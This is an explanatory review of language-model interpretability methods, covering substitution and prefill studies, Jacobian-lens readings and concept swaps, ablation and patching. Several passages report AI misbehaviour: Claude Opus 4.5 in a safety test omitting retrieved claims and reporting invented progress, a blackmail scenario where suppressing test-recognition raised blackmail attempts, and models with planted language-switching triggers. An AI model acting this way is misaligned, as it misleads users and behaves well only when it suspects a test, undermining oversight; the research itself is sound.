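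Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, used a much cruder edit. While 19 open models answered simple factual questions, a program replaced every "the" they wrote with an unrelated word such as "scarf" or "canoe". Three of the 19 models then judged the replies by majority vote. Depending on the model, 1% to 46% of replies included a remark that a word was out of place, and 62% to 97% became incoherent or fixated on the word. The models said that a word had been substituted in fewer than 0.1% of replies. Those that commented on the word usually made up an innocent cause, such as a typo, a joke of their own or a mistake in the user's question. Gemma 4 31B, asked for the capital of Australia, wrote "Canoeberra is canoeberra. Wait, I mean Canberra".

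Cetoli also measured the surprisal of the eight tokens after each substitution and subtracted the average for an unedited answer to the same question. Surprisal rose for all 19 models, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats (the unit of surprisal with natural logarithms). A rise of 0.54 means that the tokens were, on average, 58% as probable. The model with the largest rise, gpt-oss-20B, remarked on the substituted word in 13% of replies, while the model that remarked on it most often had a rise of 0.18.

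Cetoli describes the rise as the model registering the substitution, but the rise is weak evidence that the model detected interference. Any text predictor becomes less certain after a nonsensical word, whoever wrote it. The comparison may also exaggerate the rise, because the words after "the" are often harder to predict than the average word. Measuring the same eight positions after each "the" in the unedited answer would have controlled for this.

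### Why a question gets a different answer

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) looked inside a model for the difference between what it reports and how it continues text. They first had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts, then had each model read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The gap was 0.1 to 0.4 nats for models of about 70 billion parameters and almost zero for those of about 2 billion. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B did not show this gap.

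Part of the explanation is how surprising each word is. If H is the entropy before a token, S the surprisal of that token and H′ the entropy after it, then approximately

(H′ − H) ÷ H ≈ a × (S − H) ÷ H + β

where a is positive and β is negative in a chat and close to zero elsewhere. When the model samples its own text, S equals H on average, so the first term averages out at about zero. Typed text is usually more surprising than that, and so tends to make the model's next predictions less certain whatever it says. Asvin G. and Lindsey confirmed that the link is causal by shifting activations in the direction that represents surprise, which raised the entropy of the output.

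An ordinary sentence can have a similar effect if it departs from what the model was about to say. Asked to think of a food, the instruction-tuned Llama tends to settle on the same one before it writes anything. When the researchers started its reply with "Haggis is", its entropy over the next few hundred tokens was higher than when the same words followed a request to describe haggis. (One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but its plot and its abstract agree on this direction.)

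The researchers then told Llama to answer and afterwards report whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. On the five topics where short prefills reliably triggered detection, Llama gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. To find what produced this result, they used a form of activation patching, replacing what attention had stored about the open prompt ("Think of a food") with what it would have stored about the specific one ("Describe haggis"). The probability of "prefilled" then fell below 0.01 on four topics and to 0.16 on the fifth.

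The replacement worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the report. Llama therefore seems to compare the prompt with the answer only when it has to give a verdict. They also split the patch into two parts. The part along the directions for surprise and entropy left the verdict unchanged, and the rest reproduced the whole effect.

At least in this model and on these simple prompts, a question about editing thus triggers a different computation from the one that shaped the continuation. A model may output "not me" when asked about text it continued normally, and an edit it never reports may still make its continuation more erratic. Researchers can therefore learn more about whether wording the model didn't write distorted an experiment by comparing continuations than by asking the model.

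### Control runs

Suppose a model decides whether a shop should grant a refund. Its reasoning contains the sentence "The request came after the 30-day limit", and it rejects the request. A researcher replaces the sentence with "The fault was there from the start", which is also true according to the prompt, and wants to know whether this consideration changes the decision. Three control runs help to interpret the edit:

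- An unedited rerun keeps the original sentence and samples new continuations from there, which shows how much the decision varies anyway.
- A paraphrase states the original point in the researcher's own words, which shows what foreign wording does without a new idea.
- A resampled equivalent makes the new point in a sentence that the model itself wrote when sampled from the same place.

With the edit itself, these make four conditions. The table gives invented rates of rejection, from 100 continuations each.

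| Wording | Original point (late request) | New point (existing fault) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own | 80% (unedited rerun) | 30% (resampled equivalent) |
| Researcher's | 76% (paraphrase) | 55% (handwritten edit) |

Rejection rates differ by 25 percentage points between the handwritten edit and the unedited rerun, but this difference mixes the effects of content and wording. The new point lowers rejections by 21 points in the researcher's wording and by 50 in the model's own. These effects differ by 29 points, with a standard error of about 9, so the handwritten edit clearly understates how much the point matters here when the model raises it. The paraphrase alone made little difference, so without the resampled equivalent the researcher would have wrongly concluded that wording was unimportant.

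It is better to use several paraphrases and several resampled sentences than one of each, and to continue each several times, because any one sentence may have its own peculiarities. Researchers can use a token-probability view to check that the paraphrases are about as surprising as the edits, although the experiment with the AI agent suggests that a probable sentence can still be a poor substitute for a resampled one.

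Some edits need fewer of these controls. If the researcher picks a token from the model's own list of candidates, the unedited rerun is enough, because the model could have written that token itself. It would have written a token with a probability of 10%, for example, in one run out of ten. Typed text is the best fit for studying how the model handles other people's words, such as a person's corrections to a draft. In other cases, a large shift that the paraphrases do not produce is good evidence that the content can influence the outcome. Finding no shift is much weaker evidence that it can't, since Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences had almost no effect where resampled sentences with a similar meaning had a large effect.

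Sometimes the model never makes the new point on its own, so there is no resampled equivalent of the edit. If the point does not appear in 300 samples, its probability at that position is very likely below 1%. The researcher can still compare the edit with the paraphrases, but the result applies to a line of thought the model hardly ever takes there.

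## Reading intermediate layers as words

All the tests so far work through text. With access to the activations, a researcher can also apply a lens, which translates the vector at any layer and token position into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. The list sometimes contains a word that is in neither the prompt nor the answer, such as "spider" when the question is how many legs a web-spinning animal has. The researcher has to change the activation to find out whether the model uses that word.

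### The logit lens

The matrix that converts the final activation into logits, the unembedding matrix W_U, has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Before using it, the model normalises the activation to bring it to a standard scale. The logit lens applies the same two operations to the activation h at an earlier layer ℓ:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = W_U · norm(h_ℓ)

The top tokens are those the model would rank highest if the later layers added nothing. The method needs no training and very little computation, so a program can fill a grid with the top tokens for every layer and position in one run.

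*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, shows the words read from layers 15 to 30 of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, for the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The lower layers in this range gave possible next words such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

At earlier layers, the logit lens tends to produce noise. The unembedding matrix is fitted to the last layer's output, but the layers before it change the directions that encode information in the residual stream, as well as adding new information. The matrix therefore reads an early vector in the wrong coordinates. The lens still returns a ranked list of tokens at these layers, because some token always has the highest score.

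### The seahorse emoji

In 2025, chatbots including GPT-5 and Claude insisted that there is a seahorse emoji, although Unicode, the standard that defines emoji, has none. Theia Vogel investigated this with the logit lens in a post titled *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?*

*Is there a seahorse emoji?*, a blog post on the same puzzle, relays Brian Huang's explanation. To write "hello", a model has to build a final vector similar to the one for "hello" in the unembedding matrix. To write a seahorse emoji, it builds a vector that amounts to "seahorse" plus "emoji". For most animals, a sum like this would be close to the vector for the right token. No such token exists for a seahorse emoji, so the matrix gives the highest score to a different token.

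A lens can support the first half of this account, because tokens for both ideas should rank high in the layers before the output. The second half is an inference from how unembedding works. A researcher could test it by removing the seahorse part of the activation and checking whether the model then writes a different emoji.

The lens provides no evidence about why models respond as if the seahorse emoji exists. In a passage quoted in *llms and the seahorse emoji*, Vogel guesses that many people in the training data may believe it exists, or that models may generalise from the many other sea animals that have an emoji.

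### Correcting the coordinates

The tuned lens is meant to make the earlier layers readable. For each layer, researchers train a linear map and a constant vector so that the translated activation predicts the model's final output as well as possible. Because it predicts the final output well, the lens is less useful for finding intermediate steps. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) compared lenses on a question whose answer was "red" and which required the model to think of Mars first. From 38% of the way through the layers, the tuned lens ranked "red" first, and "Mars" appeared only lower in the ranking. In the earliest layers, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant, which is the same for every input.

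Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, proposed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in the same paper. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. If someone nudges one number in an activation at layer ℓ, each number in the final activation shifts a little, and the Jacobian lists these shifts for every pair of numbers. The researchers compute it for the effect of position t on itself and on all later positions t′, then average:

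J_ℓ = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of [ ∂h_final,t′ ÷ ∂h_ℓ,t ]

The average covers 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text that resembles the model's training data. The result is one square matrix per layer, which stands in for all the layers above it:

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ) )

If J_ℓ leaves the activation unchanged, this gives the same ranking as the logit lens. For an example where the rankings differ, suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, and the unembedding matrix used the first as the score for "spider" and the second as the score for "eight". If the activation at a middle layer is (0.5, 2), the logit lens ranks "eight" first, leaving out normalisation. Now suppose the later layers, on average, turn each unit of the second number into 0.9 units of the first, and each unit of the first into 0.2 units of the second. Then J_ℓ turns the activation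 into (1.8, 0.1), so "spider" ranks first.

The averaging matters because a concept is used in only one way in a single prompt. In the question about legs, nudging the activation towards "spider" also makes "eight" more likely. In most other texts it doesn't, so the effect on "eight" should fade over many prompts, while the effect on "spider" remains.

Including later positions matters too. Neel Nanda, who leads the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains why in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model already retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", where the word is unlikely to come next but may well come soon. According to Nanda, the original paper's single-position variants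 beat the logit lens by a small margin, so most of the J-lens's advantage comes from the later positions.

Computing the matrix takes one backward pass through the model for each dimension of the residual stream and each prompt. That is a lot of computation, but it happens only once. Afterwards, each reading takes one matrix multiplication per layer, so a lens, unlike resampling, is fast enough to consult after every edit. Ten prompts were enough for the J-lens to beat the other two lenses. Nanda's team built one for an open Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour, using four prompts and eight H200 processors.

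### Counting to five

Gurnee and colleagues explored these readings in an interactive viewer. A grid below the prompt shows the top-ranked token for every combination of token position and layer. The user can pin any token to see a heatmap of its rank in every cell. Two more columns show the full lists of ranked tokens, one across all layers at a chosen position and the other across all positions at a chosen layer, with line charts of the pinned tokens' ranks. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, announces open code and a public demonstration with open models on the website Neuronpedia.

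In the example that comes with the paper, the researchers ask Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply", and it counts to five. Some of the tokens pinned in the lens indicate that the task is counting, while "halfway" and "done" track its progress, although neither word is in the prompt or the output. "Thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness" also rank near the top. In the last few layers, the token the model is about to write replaces all of these.

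Gurnee and colleagues interpret the second group as concepts that the model holds in response to the instruction while it does something else. But these concepts may appear simply because the prompt contains the word "introspect". In a separate test, they found that mentioning a concept could bring it into the lens almost as strongly as asking the model to focus on it. This doubt does not apply to "halfway", which reflects how far the model has got, but the grid can't show whether the counting depends on it. A researcher could test this by removing "halfway" and checking whether the counting goes wrong. The heatmap also shows only tokens that someone chose to pin, usually after looking at the lists, which makes it easy to see a pattern that isn't there.

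The researchers also compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt required a known intermediate concept that was neither in the prompt nor the expected next token. They counted how often the concept was among the top tokens at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and associations, and larger for prompts in several languages, arithmetic, rhymes and typing errors. The tuned lens came last. All the concepts were single-token words, so the test gives little evidence of how much of a model's processing any of the lenses can reveal.

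Of the three, the J-lens was the worst at predicting the model's next token. A word at the top of its list is therefore not a prediction of what the model will write, and the softmax values beside it are not the model's output probabilities.

### Swapping the spider for an ant

The J-lens also provides a way to change an activation. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a lens vector, the direction at layer ℓ that belongs to one token. To exchange a concept s for another concept t, Gurnee and colleagues put the two lens vectors side by side in a matrix V, work out how much of each the activation h contains, and swap the amounts:

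c = V⁺h

h_new = h + V( σ(c) − c )

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, and σ swaps the two entries of c. The pseudoinverse is necessary because lens vectors overlap. Suppose the vectors for "spider" and "ant" both have length 1 and an inner product of 0.6, and the activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant". Its inner products with the two vectors are 3.3 and 2.3, which would make "ant" look much stronger than it is. The pseudoinverse recovers 3 and 0.5. After the swap, the activation contains 0.5 units of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and the rest of the activation is unchanged.

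Sonnet 4.5 answered 8 when given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the lens showed "spider" in the intermediate layers. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" at every token position, the answer became 6. In another example, Sonnet had to write a second line to rhyme with "The soldier marched into the night". The lens showed "fight" at the start of the new line, and the model ended the line with "the coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", it wrote "morning light". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, so the model had used the planned ending to choose the words leading up to it.

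Two larger tests measured how often swaps work. One used 50 two-step questions like the one about the spider. The other swapped a concept named in the prompt and checked whether the same swap worked for different questions about it. If "France" becomes "China", for example, the capital, the language and the continent should all change to match. This test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions per category and twelve swaps per question, for a total of 192 trials.

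| Test | Model | Expected answer came out on top |
|---|---|---|
| Unspoken intermediate, 50 questions | Haiku 4.5 | 54% |
| Unspoken intermediate, 50 questions | Sonnet 4.5 | 70% |
| Unspoken intermediate, 50 questions | Opus 4.5 | 70% |
| Named concept, normal swap | Sonnet 4.5 | 76 of 192 (40%) |
| Named concept, double strength | Sonnet 4.5 | 101 of 192 (53%) |

At double strength, the swap no longer exchanges the two amounts. In the example above, it would leave −2 units of "spider" and 5.5 of "ant", so some of the extra successes may come from pushing the activation beyond its normal range. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap. Countries were the most strongly present and swapped most reliably, and number words did worst. The model may represent small numbers in directions that don't match their tokens, or it may calculate with them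 in some other way.

A successful swap could also be misleading. If the lens vector for "spider" partly encodes "8" and the one for "ant" partly encodes "6", swapping them could change the answer directly, without any reasoning about animals. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by applying swaps at different depths. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer. If the intermediate swap had worked only through the answer encoded in the vectors, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

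They also asked whether any direction that represents a concept would work as well as a lens vector. For 90 two-step questions, they built another representation of each unspoken concept by averaging activations over prompts that imply it. They split this representation into a part that 25 lens vectors could reproduce, which accounted for only about 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the lens part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When they held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values, swapping the remainder worked in only 6% of trials. Most of the remainder's effect apparently depended on later layers writing the concept back into the lens directions.

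### Words that the model does not use

The best evidence that reading intermediate layers is not enough comes from an experiment that gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages in Spanish and other languages. The language's name never appeared in the passage. The model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all four tasks.

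The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French". Asked to name the language, the model now answered French. Asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text. Across eight passages, the swap almost always changed the answers to the two questions, but hardly ever affected the continuation or the detection of the inserted sentence. Someone who only read the lens while the model continued the passage would see "Spanish" and could easily conclude that this kept the model writing in Spanish.

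A blank reading from the lens is no evidence that the model lacks a piece of information, or even that it isn't using it. When Sonnet continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. Yet the lens showed no numbers, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties made no difference. When the researchers asked Sonnet how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

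### Finding a hypothesis

The lens can still suggest explanations that a researcher would not have thought of. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told the model that they might have implanted a thought in its activations, and started its reply with a claim to have detected one. The model's most likely answer was "elephant". The lens showed "elephant" near the top of the list at a comma in the user's message, well before the reply, and they guessed that the model was reading its answer from there. To test this, they added the lens vector for "lightning" to the user's message. The model then reported a thought about lightning, a word it had not written earlier in the reply. With 100 different concepts, it reported the added one in most trials.

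In another case, a safety test of Claude Opus 4.5, the model was searching for recent interpretability research when the tester supplied fabricated results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. Opus did not mention these claims and instead reported invented progress. At a position inside the fabricated results, the lens showed many words such as "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model thought the results were a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through text it retrieves. Nanda writes that he would not have thought of this explanation on first reading. The word lists make it plausible, but to show that the suspicion caused the omission, researchers would have to remove it from the activations and check whether the model then mentioned the claims.

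Gurnee and colleagues tried such a removal in a version of the blackmail scenario from the resampling experiments, where the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. They removed the directions of 28 such tokens from Sonnet 4.5's activations and ran the model 180 times. It wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71% without the change, and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs, up from none.

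They conclude that recognising the test was one reason for the model's good behaviour. Nanda objects that removing these directions also makes the model less likely to write the words. A model that has written "this is a test" in its reasoning will probably act on that sentence, so the experiment can't separate the effect of silent recognition from the effect of writing it down. He still expects a real effect in the same direction. A comparison run could leave the activations alone and only forbid the 28 tokens in the output. If blackmail appeared as often as it did with the directions removed, the loss of the written words would be enough to explain the result.

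### What the lens leaves out

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can label only concepts with single-token names. "Prompt injection" shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to notice that they belong together. Concepts without a short name may be spread thinly over many tokens or not show up at all. The list of tokens is also unstructured, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" can all appear on it without any sign of how the model relates them.

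In about the first third of Sonnet's layers, the readings are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or contain such content in a form the averaged Jacobian can't read. Even in the middle layers, some lists make no sense to them, and they can't tell whether these lists reflect noise from the averaging, a concept without a single-token name, or content they fail to recognise.

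The Jacobian is also only a linear approximation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), which applies the lens to language, vision and video models, shows that a lens vector is the steepest direction for raising a token's score, averaged over contexts, but this holds only for very small changes. Swapping "spider" for "ant" is a large change, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee that later layers will respond in proportion. Nanda expects the lens's errors to do more harm in interventions than in reading. Removing a lens vector takes out only part of the concept, and pushing harder to compensate also amplifies the vector's errors.

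### Attempts to repeat the results

Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, saw a draft of the paper and built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, from 25 prompts. He considers the core claims replicated, but the individual results were mixed. The experiments with several languages and with typing errors worked. Swapping an item the model had silently chosen had a weak effect in the expected direction. The rhyme and arithmetic experiments failed, which Nanda thinks may be due to a mistake in the experiment or to the weaker model. Also, if Qwen splits numbers into single digits, as many models do, it has no token for an intermediate result such as 21.

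On two-step factual questions, swapping the intermediate concept worked, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy. If "Paris" is roughly "France" plus a direction for capital cities, a model can get from champagne to Paris without two separate steps, and swapping "France" also changes "Paris". The results on Qwen therefore don't confirm that the model reasons through the intermediate concept. The difference in timing that Gurnee and colleagues found for Sonnet is better evidence, but it comes from the model's developer, and outsiders cannot repeat the experiment because the model is closed.

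Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens for whole phrases, and the team also found a pattern in them that the paper had not reported. A token meaning "what does it mean" ranked high after ambiguous text, such as a line about a drummer boy followed by an unexpected line break, and "song" or "poem" appeared soon afterwards. When the researchers steered the activations away from four such tokens, Qwen recognised fewer puns and rhymes. Removing the tokens' directions, a gentler change, had little effect. The team had also chosen the test prompts because these tokens were prominent in them. Nanda calls the finding preliminary, but it does show how much a lens's results depend on which words are in the tokenizer's vocabulary.

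*JLence*, an unreviewed reproduction on a Mac, used four open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. On a question asking for the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, the J-lens ranked "Paris" first in Gemma 2 9B six layers before the logit lens did, with "France" close behind. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the capital, language, continent and currency together.

As a control, the project also tested the swap on a question about Germany, which should not be affected if the swap concerns only France. The answer did not change in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In Gemma 2 9B, however, the top answer for the capital of Germany changed from Berlin, with probability 0.58, to Beijing, with probability 0.72. The swap had replaced something closer to "European country" than to "France". If the test had asked only about France, the swap would have looked like a complete success.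 In an interactive session, this control takes one more prompt.

JLence did not reproduce the result of the experiment with Spanish passages. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the models named, but they also continued the text in French. Removing the most active lens directions did no more specific damage to reasoning than removing random directions. The project's author suspects that only much larger models separate the two kinds of processing, and adds that the original experiment used a more elaborate method to find the active directions. It is unclear from these results whether model size or method is responsible. For the small open models that most outside researchers use, it is safer not to assume that a swap leaves routine text prediction unchanged.

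### What goes into a lens vector

Two mathematical papers examine what the averaging produces. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) splits the averaged Jacobian into channels by singular value decomposition. Channel i picks up the direction vᵢ at the earlier layer, multiplies it by a strength σᵢ and writes it out as the direction uᵢ at the end. If w is the row of the unembedding matrix for some token, that token's lens vector is

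j = Σ over i of σᵢ ⟨uᵢ, w⟩ vᵢ

where ⟨uᵢ, w⟩ measures how well the channel's output matches the token. A lens vector is thus a mixture of channels that all tokens share, and the strong channels count for most. Two tokens that match the strong channels equally well get similar lens vectors, even if the model distinguishes them through weaker ones. This could be why swapping "France" in Gemma also moved Germany's capital to Beijing, although JLence did not examine the channels.

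*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that most of the Jacobian's size comes from a small share of the position pairs that go into the average, chiefly pairs of a position with itself and pairs that involve a few particular positions. The paper treats the remaining pairs as noise and proposes building the lens only from the pairs with the largest values. It also tries to separate the two kinds of pairs, so that one lens would show what the model is about to say and another would show the concepts that matter later on.

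Because some Jacobians are far larger than others, Gurnee and colleagues tried taking the median over prompts instead of the mean. The results for Sonnet 4.5 were much the same, which suggests that unusual prompts did not distort the mean much. But each prompt's Jacobian is itself an average over positions, so the median does not remove the influence of a few dominant pairs of positions within a prompt. They also built lenses from the same position only and from later positions only, and again found fairly consistent results. The choice of pairs may therefore matter less for finding a well-known concept such as "spider" than for interpreting an unexpected word halfway down the list.

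## Switching off components to explain one token

Swapping "spider" for "ant" can show that a model uses a concept, but not which parts of the model wrote the concept into the activation or which parts turned it into an answer. OpenAI's Transformer Debugger, a 2024 tool for small language models, starts from the narrower question of why the model wrote token A at a given point rather than token B. The user enters a prompt and the two tokens. The tool ranks the model's components by how much each one pushed the output toward A over B, and the user can switch a component off and rerun the model.

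Most of these components are attention heads and neurons. Besides attention, each layer has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which contains thousands of neurons. A neuron computes one number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result back. The tool also covers the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that researchers train to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a long list, in the hope that each feature has a single meaning.

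### The logit difference

OpenAI demonstrated the tool on GPT-2 small with a task about names. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The quantity to explain is the logit difference:

D = z_A − z_B = log( p_A ÷ p_B )

The second equality holds at temperature 1. If "Mary" has a logit of 14 and "John" has 11, D is 3 and "Mary" is about 20 times as probable as "John".

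Comparing two tokens removes much that is irrelevant. Many components raise the logit of every name because the sentence calls for one, and these effects cancel in the difference. The final activation is a sum of the components' outputs, so the difference also splits into one term per component:

D = Σ over components c of o_c · (w_A − w_B)

Here o_c is the output of component c, divided by the final normalisation's scale in this run, and w_A and w_B are the rows of the unembedding matrix for the two tokens. Each term is one component's direct contribution. Researchers call this calculation direct logit attribution.

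Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, used it to study sign errors in mathematics. In one case, Qwen-2.5-72B was computing a determinant, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers, and got 323 instead of 83 because it had written a minus where a plus belonged. The researchers replayed the model's solutions up to such signs and measured how much each layer's MLP favoured the sign that the model wrote. Layer 75 favoured minus whichever sign the model wrote. When Qwen correctly wrote plus, the layer contributed an average of −1.02 logits to that plus. Layer 77 favoured plus most strongly when Qwen correctly wrote plus, so Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Qwen makes the error when nothing counteracts its constant bias towards minus.

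### Rank, read, switch off, rerun

A Transformer Debugger session starts with the ranking of components by contribution. The user reads the descriptions of the top components, guesses what one does, ablates it, and compares the new logit difference with the old one. The table continues the Mary and John example with invented numbers.

| Component | Direct contribution to D | D after ablation | Change in D |
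|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | +1.8 | 2.6 | −0.4 |
| Head 2 | +0.1 | 1.2 | −1.8 |
| Neuron 3 | −0.5 | 3.5 | +0.5 |

The ablation confirms the neuron's ranking, but the direct contributions of the two heads don't predict the effect of switching them off. Head 2 writes almost nothing that directly favours "Mary", but it might mark "John" as the name that has already appeared twice, which is information that later heads use. Direct attribution doesn't measure such indirect effects. Head 1 contributes more than anything else in the table, but switching it off lowers the difference by only 0.4 because other components make up for the remaining 1.4.

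The descriptions need checking too. A language model writes them by reading passages on which a component responded strongly and summarising what the passages have in common. According to InfoQ (2024), OpenAI's release included collections of such passages for neurons, heads and autoencoder features. Neuronpedia's *oai_attention-head*, an undated web page, lists descriptions that GPT-4o wrote with Transformer Debugger's method for attention heads. One description, for the question "what is the capital of india?", reads "attends to the word 'capital' from the start of the sequence". This is impossible if read literally, because "capital" comes after the start of the sequence and attention never fetches information from a later position. The component was also a feature of the residual stream, which does not attend to anything.

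Even an accurate description of this kind covers only when a component responds, not how it affects the output. A neuron that responds to Bible references might raise the logits of numbers, religious words or a closing bracket. Ablating the neuron shows whether it affected the choice between A and B.

### Activation patching

An ablation deletes what a component wrote. Activation patching, as in the Colosseum example, instead copies an activation from a run on one prompt (the source) into a run on another (the target). The two prompts should differ as little as possible. Researchers often express the result as a normalised effect:

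effect = ( D_patched − D_target ) ÷ ( D_source − D_target )

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it reproduced the source's full logit difference. Suppose D is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". If D is −4 for the Colosseum prompt, +6 for the Eiffel Tower prompt, and +2 for the patched run, the effect is (2 + 4) ÷ (6 + 4) = 0.6.

In this example, the top answer switches to "Paris" only when the effect exceeds 0.4. A patch with an effect of 0.35 would leave "Rome" on top, so someone who looked only at the answer could think the site held nothing relevant. Effects at different sites don't have to add up to 1. If the same information passes through layers 20 and 21, patching either one can give an effect of 0.6.

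The choice of prompts limits what the experiment can find. The answer to each prompt is a city, so the components that make the model name a city carry much the same information in both runs. Patching them therefore has little effect, even though they may be essential.

Ablation and patching can also give different results without either being wrong. If two heads each supply the building's location, and one alone would be enough, removing either head changes little, but patching in either head's output may switch the answer. Patching tests whether the information at a site is enough to change the output in this context, while ablation tests whether the model needs that information there.

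### When other components make up for the loss

The shortfall of 1.4 for head 1 could have several causes. Other components may already write the same information. Later components may write more when the head is removed, which researchers call self-repair. Part of the effect can also come from the final normalisation, which scales the vector to a standard size. If removing a component makes the vector 10% shorter, all the remaining contributions grow by about 11%. To see what happened, a researcher can recompute every component's direct contribution after the ablation and look for those that changed.

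*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) provides a probable case of redundancy. The paper examines models with a planted trigger that makes them switch languages, and ablates attention heads that both the trigger and ordinary prompts rely on. The ablation made the models' predictions much worse for German, but in the models with 8 and 24 billion parameters it had almost no effect for French. The suggested reason is that the developers trained these models on a great deal of French, which gave them backup mechanisms for controlling French output. That is plausible, but the ablation would also have little effect if the chosen heads had little to do with French. Ablating more groups of heads together could help distinguish the two explanations.

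Agarwal and colleagues found a clearer contrast between models. In Llama-3.3-70B, they subtracted a single direction, which represents the sign, from the residual stream, and this flipped 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in calculus problems not used to find the direction. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 69% to 99%. In Phi-4, the layers that write the sign were at the same relative depth and just as easy to identify, but the same intervention flipped almost no signs. About 15 layers in Phi-4 contribute to the sign, and the sign's median lead is 17.8 logits, or odds of more than 50 million to one. If the 15 layers contributed equally, removing one would still leave a lead of about 16.6 logits.

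A null result from one ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component plays no part. At the same strength, the intervention that succeeded in Llama also changed correct minus signs to plus, while correct plus signs survived in all 72 cases. It moved the model from minus to plus whether or not minus was right. The same late layers write correct and incorrect signs, so finding them explains how the sign reached the output but not why it was wrong.

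### Values the model never produces

An ablation can also have a large effect even when the component carries little information about the prompt. Suppose a neuron's value lies between 4 and 6 on all ordinary text, and later layers have come to rely on a value of about 5. Setting the neuron to zero removes that constant as well as anything specific to the prompt. Later layers then receive values that never occurred in training, and the model's answer may change for that reason alone.

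Setting the neuron to its average of 5 avoids this problem. If its value on the prompt was 5.2, the intervention removes only the 0.2 that distinguishes this text from others. But when a researcher replaces many components at once, their average values may never occur together. Taking all the values from one other real prompt keeps them consistent with each other, though they may still be inconsistent with the rest of the run.

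In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) took whole-layer activations from a run in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly compared 9.8 and 9.11, and copied them into a run with differently formatted text. The model then output strings of slashes and "php". Sandoval concludes that the two formats produce incompatible representations, but the explanation may be simpler. One prompt had extra tokens at the start and he copied activations by position, so the activation for one word was probably copied onto a different word.

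A researcher can guard against such breakdowns by checking the rest of the output. If an ablation changes A into B but the model stays fluent and still answers unrelated questions correctly, the ablation is more likely to have affected this choice specifically. The researcher can also compare the ablation with random interventions of the same size. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, subtracting random directions had no effect on the signs.

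### Monitor and the number 9.11

In October 2024, the research lab Transluce released Monitor, a browser tool for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One of its demonstrations examined a well-known chatbot error, the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Monitor uses a database of descriptions of all the model's neurons. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) produced the descriptions with a specially trained 8-billion-parameter model, and report in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* that these score about as well as a human expert's on automated measures.

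After the model answers, Monitor lists active neurons, and an AI assistant groups those with related descriptions and points out groups that seem out of place. The user can then type a concept in ordinary words and turn the matching neurons up or down. When the model compared 9.8 and 9.11, the groups that seemed out of place concerned the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. These groups suggest that the model may have made its error by reading the numbers as U.S. dates or Bible verses, since 9/11 comes after 9/8 and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8.

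According to Sandoval, turning these concepts down reduced the error rate by 21%. He doesn't make clear whether that means 21 percentage points or 21% of the original rate. If the error rate had been 50%, the first would bring it down to 29% and the second to about 40%.

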